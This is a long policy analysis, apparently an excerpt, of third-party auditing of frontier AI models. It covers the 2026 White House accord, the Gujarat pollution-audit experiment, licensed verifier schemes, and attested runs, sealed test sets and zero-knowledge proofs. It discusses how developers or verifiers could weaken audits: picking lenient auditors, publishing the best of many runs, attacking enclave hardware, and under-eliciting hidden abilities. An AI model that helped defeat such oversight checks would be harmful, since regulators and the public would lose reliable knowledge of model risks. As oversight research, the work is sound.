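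The "similarly safe" exception is the more troublesome of the two, because the developer has to judge that the new model cannot do anything significantly more dangerous than the old one. It bases that judgement largely on its own benchmark results and its knowledge of how the models differ. If its tests miss a new ability, the developer may also skip the outside evaluation that might have found it. The exception for a failed search reflects a real shortage of evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms may use the shortage as an excuse for not hiring one.

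Even so, the Code fills some of the gaps in the accord. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office any reports from its external evaluators, or explain why it used none. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power was due to begin in August 2026. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times SB 53's maximum for a violation. Meta, which signed the White House accord, declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

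The Code mostly requires something like AAL-1, because the evaluators test a particular model and need not examine the company that developed it.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House had collected voluntary promises from AI companies before. In 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, 16 companies made eight commitments, including testing by outsiders, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reporting publicly on what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had kept these commitments.

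The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores for the 16 companies. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of the scores. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed.

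The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI first at 83% and Apple last at 13%. Five of the 2026 signatories were in the study: OpenAI, Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%). Their scores average 71%. xAI was not in the study because it had not joined in 2023. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply 17%.

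A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures do not mean that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its weights. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models of that kind. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

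It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything, because the study has no comparison group of companies that promised nothing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they have commercial reasons to do that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because the commitments already matched how they did business.

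Most relevant to the accord, Wang and colleagues often could not tell whether a company had kept a promise, even with a detailed rubric and 15 months or more after nearly all the companies had signed. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance after six months. The December deadlines partly follow this advice, since a company can prove that it has hired an auditor. But the companies have not promised any public report by the end of March 2027, six months after the accord.

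### The case for promising first

Defenders of voluntary standards can argue that they take effect sooner than laws. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is 93 days after the signing, whereas the compulsory audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 would not have begun until 2030. By then, the tests described in a rule written in 2025 might also have stopped working, as FrontierMath did in less than two years.

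Wang and colleagues, though critical, give further reasons for voluntary commitments. Companies can try different ways of meeting one, whereas under a law they may concentrate on reducing their legal risk. They can also use the same approach in countries with different legal systems. This flexibility is valuable while evaluators still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities, because a statute might lock in a poor method. The accord allows for its measures to become law later, when legislators could see which kinds of audit had found anything.

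The task force may also make the industry's standards enforceable. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). US stockbrokers already have one, FINRA, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal regulator. An AI equivalent with those powers could set minimum qualifications for auditors and penalise companies that ignored their findings. Without them, it would add little to the meetings the companies have already agreed to hold.

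The argument from speed works better for setting standards than for enforcing them. Companies can abandon a voluntary standard as fast as they adopted it, and a company that pays for a thorough audit has no protection against a rival that buys a cheap one. Legislators are also not always slow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists Illinois among the states that have already passed AI safety laws, and the Illinois law requires audits. The law firm also sees a legal risk in the voluntary route, because competitors who meet to agree on standards may face antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

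## Who chooses and pays the auditor: licensed verifiers and an experiment in Gujarat

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. A company that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different firm next time, and the auditor knows this. American legislators have been working on a system in which government licenses the auditors, but companies would still usually hire them. An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on how much it matters who hires the auditor.

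### From an outcome to a certificate

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that government licenses to certify AI developers against set outcomes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by a nonprofit that campaigns for the model, keeps three roles apart: government sets the standard, the developer builds the system, and the IVO tests it. The process has four steps:

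1. The state sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model will help somebody carry out a cyberattack. It does not tell developers how to achieve it.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence. Each explains what it would measure, how it would measure it, and what it would do about a developer that fell short.
3. A developer hires one of the licensed organisations, which examines the developer's models and practices and certifies them if they meet the standard.
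4. The certificate brings a legal benefit, usually some protection if somebody later sues the developer over harm.

The IVO keeps checking after that, because the models keep changing. It can withdraw the certificate, and the state can withdraw the IVO's licence.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August 2026 AI Frontiers essay from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces the origins of the idea of licensed verifiers and then criticises it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold to account. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, which he calls private governance and compares to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

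### The case for private verifiers

Advocates of private verification argue that officials understand frontier models less well than their developers do, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. A private verifier can hire specialists and change its tests as models change. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the main federal bill for this reason. The bill keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and has licensed organisations judge whether each developer's safety framework is good enough.

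In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several verifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Nobody yet knows which approach works best, and competition would test several at once. Ball also wants verifiers to oversee whole companies instead of single models, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and a company's internal models and research practices matter too. A verifier could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

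Joining would be voluntary, so the scheme would have to offer developers something better than ordinary law does. It would protect them from tort claims, which are lawsuits seeking compensation for harm, when the harm came from a customer's misuse of their model. Ball recognises the danger that verifiers will compete for customers by being lenient, and includes safeguards against it.

Fathom insists that IVOs must test the models directly, with their own tools, and compares this to crash-testing a car. This is more than the accord requires of auditors. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary part better.

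A developer that volunteers for certification wants to impress customers or insurers, who will not be impressed by a certificate from a verifier known to be easy. But a developer that has to be certified by law may only want to pass, and would then prefer the easiest verifier.

Both advocates have a stake in the idea. Fathom has spent two years developing and promoting it, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal.

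### Connecticut, California and Congress

Connecticut was the first state to enact an IVO scheme, a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant lists the risks it would check, proposes its own definition of an acceptable level for each, and sets measurable targets. The department agrees on the scope and minimum auditing standards with each IVO it approves.

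Connecticut therefore approves outcomes that the verifiers draft, whereas in the textbook model the state sets them. So verifiers could compete for customers by proposing easy targets as well as by judging leniently, and the department would have to spot the easy targets when it reads the applications.

A Connecticut certificate gives a developer fairly limited legal benefit. The developer can use it as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a risk the verification covered. It cannot use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

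The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have created a state commission to choose the independent verification organizations (IVOs).

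The state senate gave SB 813 final approval on 30 August, and it became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), although LawAI's essay counted it as having failed. The final text has no immunity, presumption or commission (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing IVOs. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

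California's law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or set an acceptable level of risk. The state will check auditors' expertise and independence. Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, that creates a public register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

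The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make verification compulsory for developers that in the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Each developer would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, and give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

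The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer would get no official preview. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's use. A developer that violated its duties, for example by refusing access, could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

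The bill's standard for passing is hard to measure. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and the possible disaster would cost $900 billion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, because the expected loss is $9 billion, but fails if the chance is 2%, because the expected loss is $18 billion. No test can distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 2% chance, so the verdict would depend on the verifier's judgement, and a wish to keep the client can do the most damage when the verdict is a matter of judgement.

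Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending in a House committee. That version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Trahan has since revised it to leave stronger state laws in place. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the revised bill still relies on IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it by then.

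The three schemes compare as follows, with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July:

| | Connecticut pilot | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | Department of Consumer Protection, five IVOs at most | Government Operations Agency | Under secretary of commerce |
| Who selects the IVO | A developer that wants one | A developer that wants one | The developer, which must have one |
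| Who pays | Not specified | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not by result | Not specified for IVOs |
| What verification earns | Evidence in private injury and property suits | An audit counts as relevant in suits over harm | Compliance with a legal duty |
| Grounds for losing the licence | Include misleading methods, lack of independence, and harm that reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods | Still to be written; must consider misstatements, conflicts of interest and poor security | Include lack of independence, obsolete methods, and approved models that prove inadequately safe |

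The FRONTIER Act explicitly bans payment by result only for a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations and requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are. Those regulations could restrict how developers pay IVOs or merely require disclosure.

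### LawAI's objection

LawAI argues that all these schemes are flawed because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so an IVO's income would depend on the companies it is supposed to judge. LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would stand to lose money if they misjudged the risk.

Advocates reply that a lenient verifier puts its licence at risk. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for letting government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough to deter leniency depends partly on how many clients the verifier has.

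Suppose an IVO has n clients that each pay the same fee, F, and it finds a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client with probability q, at an expected cost of qF. If it hides the problem, the government finds out with probability p and revokes its licence, which costs it all n fees, so the expected cost is pnF. An IVO that cared only about fees would hide the problem when

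q > np.

With p at 0.1 and eight clients, hiding the problem is profitable only if an honest report would lose the client more than 80% of the time. With a single client, that threshold falls to 10%. Frontier AI has very few potential clients. If five IVOs shared the six signatories of the White House accord, four of them would have only one each. An IVO could reduce its dependence by also working for smaller AI companies, but a frontier developer would probably still be its largest client.

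A ban on payment by result does little to change this, because the company can pay the full fee for an unwelcome report and choose a different auditor next time. California's rule prevents the crudest kind of pressure but leaves q unchanged.

Licence rules mainly affect p. Some of Connecticut's grounds for revocation depend on a verified model having caused harm, so they would not expose a false claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability until somebody had used that ability. The FRONTIER Act requires revocation even without harm if models an IVO verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but the government would need its own way of discovering that a model was unsafe.

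The bill also weakens another possible deterrent, the threat of lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity has a sensible purpose, since few organisations would certify a frontier model if a single mistake could bankrupt them. But an IVO that was merely careless would risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

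### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat had a similar arrangement for industrial pollution. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits. The auditors needed the state's approval, but each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random to have audits under new rules, while the rest went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules made four changes:

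- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory had no choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the factory.
- A second team returned to a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had agreed well with the second team's.

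Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust that come out of a chimney. The repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%, so the audits were catching roughly one violation in eight. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit, a cluster that real measurements would not have produced.

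Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they too reported more truthfully under the new incentives, so it is hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest or incompetent firms.

Factories with the new audits also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. This modest average reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator once it had accurate readings.

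These results strongly support LawAI's objection, because state approval had not kept the auditors honest while factories chose and paid them. In the terms used above, random assignment and the common pool brought q close to zero, because an honest auditor no longer had a client to lose. The repeat measurements raised p.

The factories got the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Independent payment might not have been enough without the second team. An auditor with a guaranteed fee has no reason to please the factory, but it can still save money by inventing the readings instead of doing the work properly. A legislature that adopted pooled payment without the repeat checks could not assume it would get the same results.

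### A chimney and a model

A second team can measure the same chimney. Suppose each team's readings have a standard deviation of 10% around the true value. Two honest readings will then differ by more than about 28% only one time in twenty. An auditor who reports half the true emissions will nearly always stand out, and a regulator can punish large gaps without punishing many honest auditors.

Measurements of AI models are much less precise. Even under METR's standard scoring rule, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 5 to 40 hours. If a second team produced an equally uncertain estimate from its own set of tasks, the two estimates could differ by a factor of more than four without either team being dishonest. The difference could be far larger if the teams scored cheating attempts differently.

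A regulator that paid verifiers for agreeing with a second team, as in the experiment's second year, would then struggle to decide how much disagreement to allow. A narrow tolerance would penalise honest verifiers for using different methods, but one wide enough to avoid this would also let a verifier halve its estimate to please a client. Rewarding agreement could also lead verifiers to use the same standard tests and all miss the same ability.

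Repeat checks are still of some use for testing a claim that a model can't do a task. If a second team gets the model to do it, the claim is refuted, even if the two teams used very different methods. But the first team may have worked honestly and missed a clever prompt, so its failure to find the ability is weak evidence of misconduct.

The parts of an audit that resemble a chimney reading are easier to check. A second team can rerun the recorded prompts on the same version of the model, count the attempts, confirm that the safety filters were off and compare the published score with the logs. The auditor would have to explain any large discrepancy. The second team could also check whether the auditor spent as many hours on elicitation as it reported. The Gujarat method could therefore get verifiers to report honestly what they did and found, but a regulator could not use it to determine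 whether they had looked hard enough.

There would also be fewer audits of AI developers than of factories. With hundreds of factories, a regulator can check a sample of audits and still learn how reliable each auditor is. An IVO with one frontier client might produce only two regular reports a year under the FRONTIER Act. If the government checked one report in five at random, it would have a 36% chance of checking that IVO at least once in a given year. With so few reports, it could instead check every one, but it would need enough skilled people for a second team.

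The FRONTIER Act would already allow this. The under secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it. But the bill doesn't require such checks or make them random. In Gujarat, every auditor under the new rules knew that a second team might check their work, which gave them a reason to be accurate even in cases that nobody checked.

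Random assignment is also harder in AI. A pollution auditor needs much the same skills and equipment at every factory, whereas an evaluator who understands biological weapons may know little about detecting hidden objectives. Evaluators inside a company take time to learn its systems, and frequent reassignment would waste much of that knowledge. Developers would also worry if a randomly chosen verifier had just come from a competitor.

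Finally, the Gujarat regulator could penalise factories that exceeded legal pollution limits. More honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. California's law sets no comparable limit for AI, and a developer there that does not want an honest audit can decline to have one.

### Other ways to pay for an audit

Developers could pay into a common fund, as Gujarat's experiment suggests. According to Fathom, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's blueprint, from about the same time, would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom considers it the weakest of the recent proposals on this point.

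A small levy would be enough to pay for verification. At 0.1% of revenue, even a developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold would pay about $1.7 million a year, more than the estimated minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, so Congress could fund verification in a similar way.

Paying IVOs from a fund solves only half the problem if each developer still chooses which IVO gets the money, because IVOs would still need to please developers to get paid, as they do now. Someone else has to choose. A regulator could draw at random from the IVOs qualified for a particular risk and let the developer object to one or two of them on stated grounds, such as recent work for a competitor.

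Fixed terms would deal with the waste from frequent reassignment. A regulator could appoint a verifier for, say, three years, and the developer would have no power to renew the appointment. The verifier would have time to learn the company's systems and no reason to worry about pleasing the company to be reappointed. It might still hope for a job at the company afterwards, so the rules would have to cover that too.

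An evaluator funded by donors, as METR is, still depends on developers for access. A legal right to access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would remove much of that dependence. It would help less if the developer could still replace the verifier, because the right belongs to whichever IVO the developer has hired.

Government could also do the testing itself. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the current federal proposals, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Public evaluators have no client to lose, but they answer to a government that may want its country's companies to succeed. They would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists whom the companies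 pay very well. Advocates of IVOs doubt that a public agency could keep up with the technology.

None of these arrangements rewards a verifier for working hard enough to find a well-hidden ability. Independent payment removes the penalty for finding one, but a flat fee is the same whether the verifier spends two weeks or two months on elicitation. A common fund could pay a bonus to any verifier that demonstrated a dangerous ability after another had reported it absent. A third party can confirm such a demonstration, so the bonus would not depend on two teams agreeing about a number. The bonus would also preserve some of the competition that Ball wants, because verifiers would compete to find what others had missed instead of competing for the developer's approval.

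## Proving that a test was run as reported: attested runs and sealed test sets

The second team in Gujarat could measure a factory's chimney emissions without anyone revealing a secret. Rerunning an AI test requires both the model and the test, and the owner of each has good reason to keep it private. Questions that an evaluator sends to the developer may end up in the next model's training data, and if the developer hands over its model's weights, somebody may copy or steal them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that high-stakes outside evaluations have always required one side to take that risk.

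The evaluator usually takes the risk of exposing its test, sending its questions through the developer's systems under a contract that forbids keeping them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret. They also cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models it examined. Cryptography and secure hardware can let both sides keep their secrets and still give readers evidence of what happened in the test.

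### Sealing the test in advance

A hash function turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, a file with one changed character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. An evaluator that publishes a file's hash therefore fixes the file's contents without revealing them, which is called a cryptographic commitment.

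Suppose a developer claims that its model can't write working attacks on a certain kind of software. The evaluator prepares one file, which contains:

- 200 tasks
- the scoring rule: one attempt per task, with a point for a working attack and nothing for a partial one
- the pass mark: the claim stands if the model solves fewer than 20 tasks
- a long random number

The evaluator publishes the file's hash on Monday. On Wednesday the model solves 23 tasks, so the claim fails. The developer argues that 25 would have been a fairer pass mark, or that four of the tasks were badly written, and an evaluator that wants to keep its client might agree. But a file with a pass mark of 25 or with only 196 tasks would not match Monday's hash. An evaluator that planned the switch from the start would need two versions of the file with the same hash. With a standard 256-bit hash, finding them would take about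 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second.

The random number stops people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, somebody who already had the tasks and the scoring rule could find the pass mark by hashing 201 versions of the file, one for each mark from 0 to 200, and seeing which matched. In a dispute, the evaluator can show the file to an adjudicator, who recomputes the hash, while the tasks stay secret from everyone else.

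An evaluator could publish ten hashes with ten different pass marks and later reveal only the convenient one, so each commitment should name the claim it belongs to and appear in a public log that allows only one commitment per claim. The hash also doesn't show that anyone ran the test, or on which model.

### What an attested audit records

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, fill that gap with a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The design is meant to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing what is inside. The hardware holds a secret key, which it uses to sign attestations, statements that a particular program ran on particular inputs. An audit goes like this:

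1. The enclave starts up from a published set of software and creates a new pair of encryption keys. It signs a statement containing the public key and hashes of the software it has loaded.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this statement, then encrypt their material so that only this enclave can open it. The developer sends the model. The auditor sends the test questions and the code that runs and scores the test.
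3. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the model in a closed-off area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the record.
4. The enclave releases a single overall result, with a signed attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions, the auditor's code and the enclave's own software.
5. The attestation goes into a public log.

A reader can check the result without access to the model or the questions. The reader verifies the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compares the hash of the enclave's software with the hash of the published version, which anyone can rebuild. If the auditor committed to the test beforehand, the test's hash should also match the one in that commitment.

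Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's secure hardware. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The enclave had limited memory and no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, so they compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely.

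| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU. At the table's prices, the attested run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's text gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for the run without an enclave. The enclave only about doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the increase came from not using a GPU.

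Compression is a more serious problem than cost for safety claims. The enclave can prove that a compressed copy came from a particular full model, and Schnabl and colleagues would accept an audit of the copy as a valid approximation of the original. That is reasonable when the claim is that the model can do something, since the full model will probably do better, but risky when the claim is that it can't, because the copy may fail at something the full model can do.

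### A secret model meets a secret test

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has its own secure enclave, and Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from using it at less than 5%. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the chip in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The trial took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

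The first test in which both the model and the prompts were actually secret followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller proprietary models, into an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, which the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's replies.

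Both sides must approve all the code before the enclave runs it, but the code that operates a model contains trade secrets. The planned solution lets a developer black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google couldn't fully meet this condition because replacing Gemini's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted some code it could not inspect.

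Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders cannot exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it. Anyone who suspected Google of cheating would therefore still have to trust Google for part of the proof. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps and plan to work on them. The pilot tested whether two organisations could protect their secrets from each other. They report no score for Gemini, so no evaluation claim depended on the result.

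Larger models will be harder to test this way, because they run on many chips and the connections between the chips need protection too. There is also no standard procedure yet. According to *Cove*, a paper on audits involving several parties that distrust one another, existing audit schemes each use a custom protocol.

### How far to trust the hardware

Anyone who obtained a chip's secret key could sign attestations for tests that never took place. The guarantees also assume that the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. The signature can remain valid even if the software around the chip has flaws.

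Such flaws turned up in a system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI inside enclaves. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems found before launch, eight of them serious. In some cases, an insider could have tampered with the system and it would still have passed attestation, because the signed hashes did not cover everything the enclave loaded. Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the basic idea of enclaves, but expects other systems to have similar flaws.

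The security firm CENSUS examined the type of Google machine later used for Gemini. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* reports that the basic protections worked as intended, but that source code for some low-level software was not available for inspection.

Physical attacks are a particular concern for evaluation claims because enclaves offer less protection against someone who can open the machine, and the machine may well be in the developer's own building. A developer that stood to forfeit a $900 million bond would have a strong reason to attempt such an attack. An auditor could reduce this risk by choosing the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider governments checking on each other in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and warn that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-funded state. *Hardware-Level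 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments can rely on it.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose there are two makers, and each one's hardware has an independent 5% chance of being broken. If a reader requires both attestations to agree, the chance that both are unreliable is only 0.25%. But the model and the test are now in two places, and the chance that at least one place leaks is almost 10%.

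### Mathematical proof and escrow

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation produced a stated result without revealing the secret data used, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores. The developer publishes the model's answers, a hash of its weights, and a proof that weights with that hash produced those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

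However, the developer needs the questions to produce the proof, and in this system the questions are public. The method therefore protects the model but not the test. An evaluator could commit to its questions and reveal them only when the run begins, but it could not safely reuse them.

South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including a GPT-2-style language model. Proofs for larger models are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took about two. At that rate, a test of 500 questions with one inference each would need about 54 hours of proving. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, cite a proving time of up to 15 minutes per token for a model with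 13 billion parameters, while some frontier models have more than a trillion.

Researchers are reducing the time and computation that proofs require in several ways. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can share the work. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which deals with proofs about training, the developer computes a commitment to its released weights once and reuses it in later audits. The paper's time estimates cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they are sums of measurements of single operations, not timings of a complete run. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster protocol that takes about 12 milliseconds to check. It reveals values along a path through the network, so it is closer to a spot check than a proof of the whole computation.

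In an escrow arrangement, which needs no new mathematics, the developer and the evaluator both deposit their material with a neutral party that runs the test and releases only the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a similar program in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that data owners can submit private datasets and model developers can submit models, beginning with models that handle both images and text. NIST tests the models on data their developers cannot see. It is unclear whether a developer must hand over a copy of its weights or only provide access to the model.

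A neutral party can run a model of any size at normal speed if it has enough computers. But both sides must trust its staff and security, and holding several companies' best models would make it an attractive target for thieves. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that rival governments would all trust "a tall order". Companies in one country could agree on a host more easily, though the developers with the most valuable models would have the most to lose.

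### What a valid proof leaves open

If the hardware and software are sound, an attested audit proves that specific code ran a specific test on a model with a given hash and produced a given score. A developer could no longer invent the score, change the questions afterwards or secretly use a different model for the test.

An attested score can still be far below what the model can do, as METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Attestation establishes which prompts, tools and limits were used, since they are in the hashed code, and an expert allowed to read that code can judge whether the tester made a serious attempt to elicit the model's capabilities. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to evaluate even when the security problems are solved.

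A developer can also attest many runs and publish one. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best. Suppose each of 27 equally capable versions solves half of all tasks of some kind. On a test of 100 such tasks, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of the 27 will typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. A developer could publish the best score as evidence of ability or the worst as evidence of inability, and either would have a valid attestation.

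A sealed test makes this harder because the developer can't practise on questions it hasn't seen. In the Gemini set-up, nothing runs without the evaluator's approval, so the evaluator knows about every run of its test. For readers to know too, the enclave would have to log each run when it starts, before anyone has seen the score.

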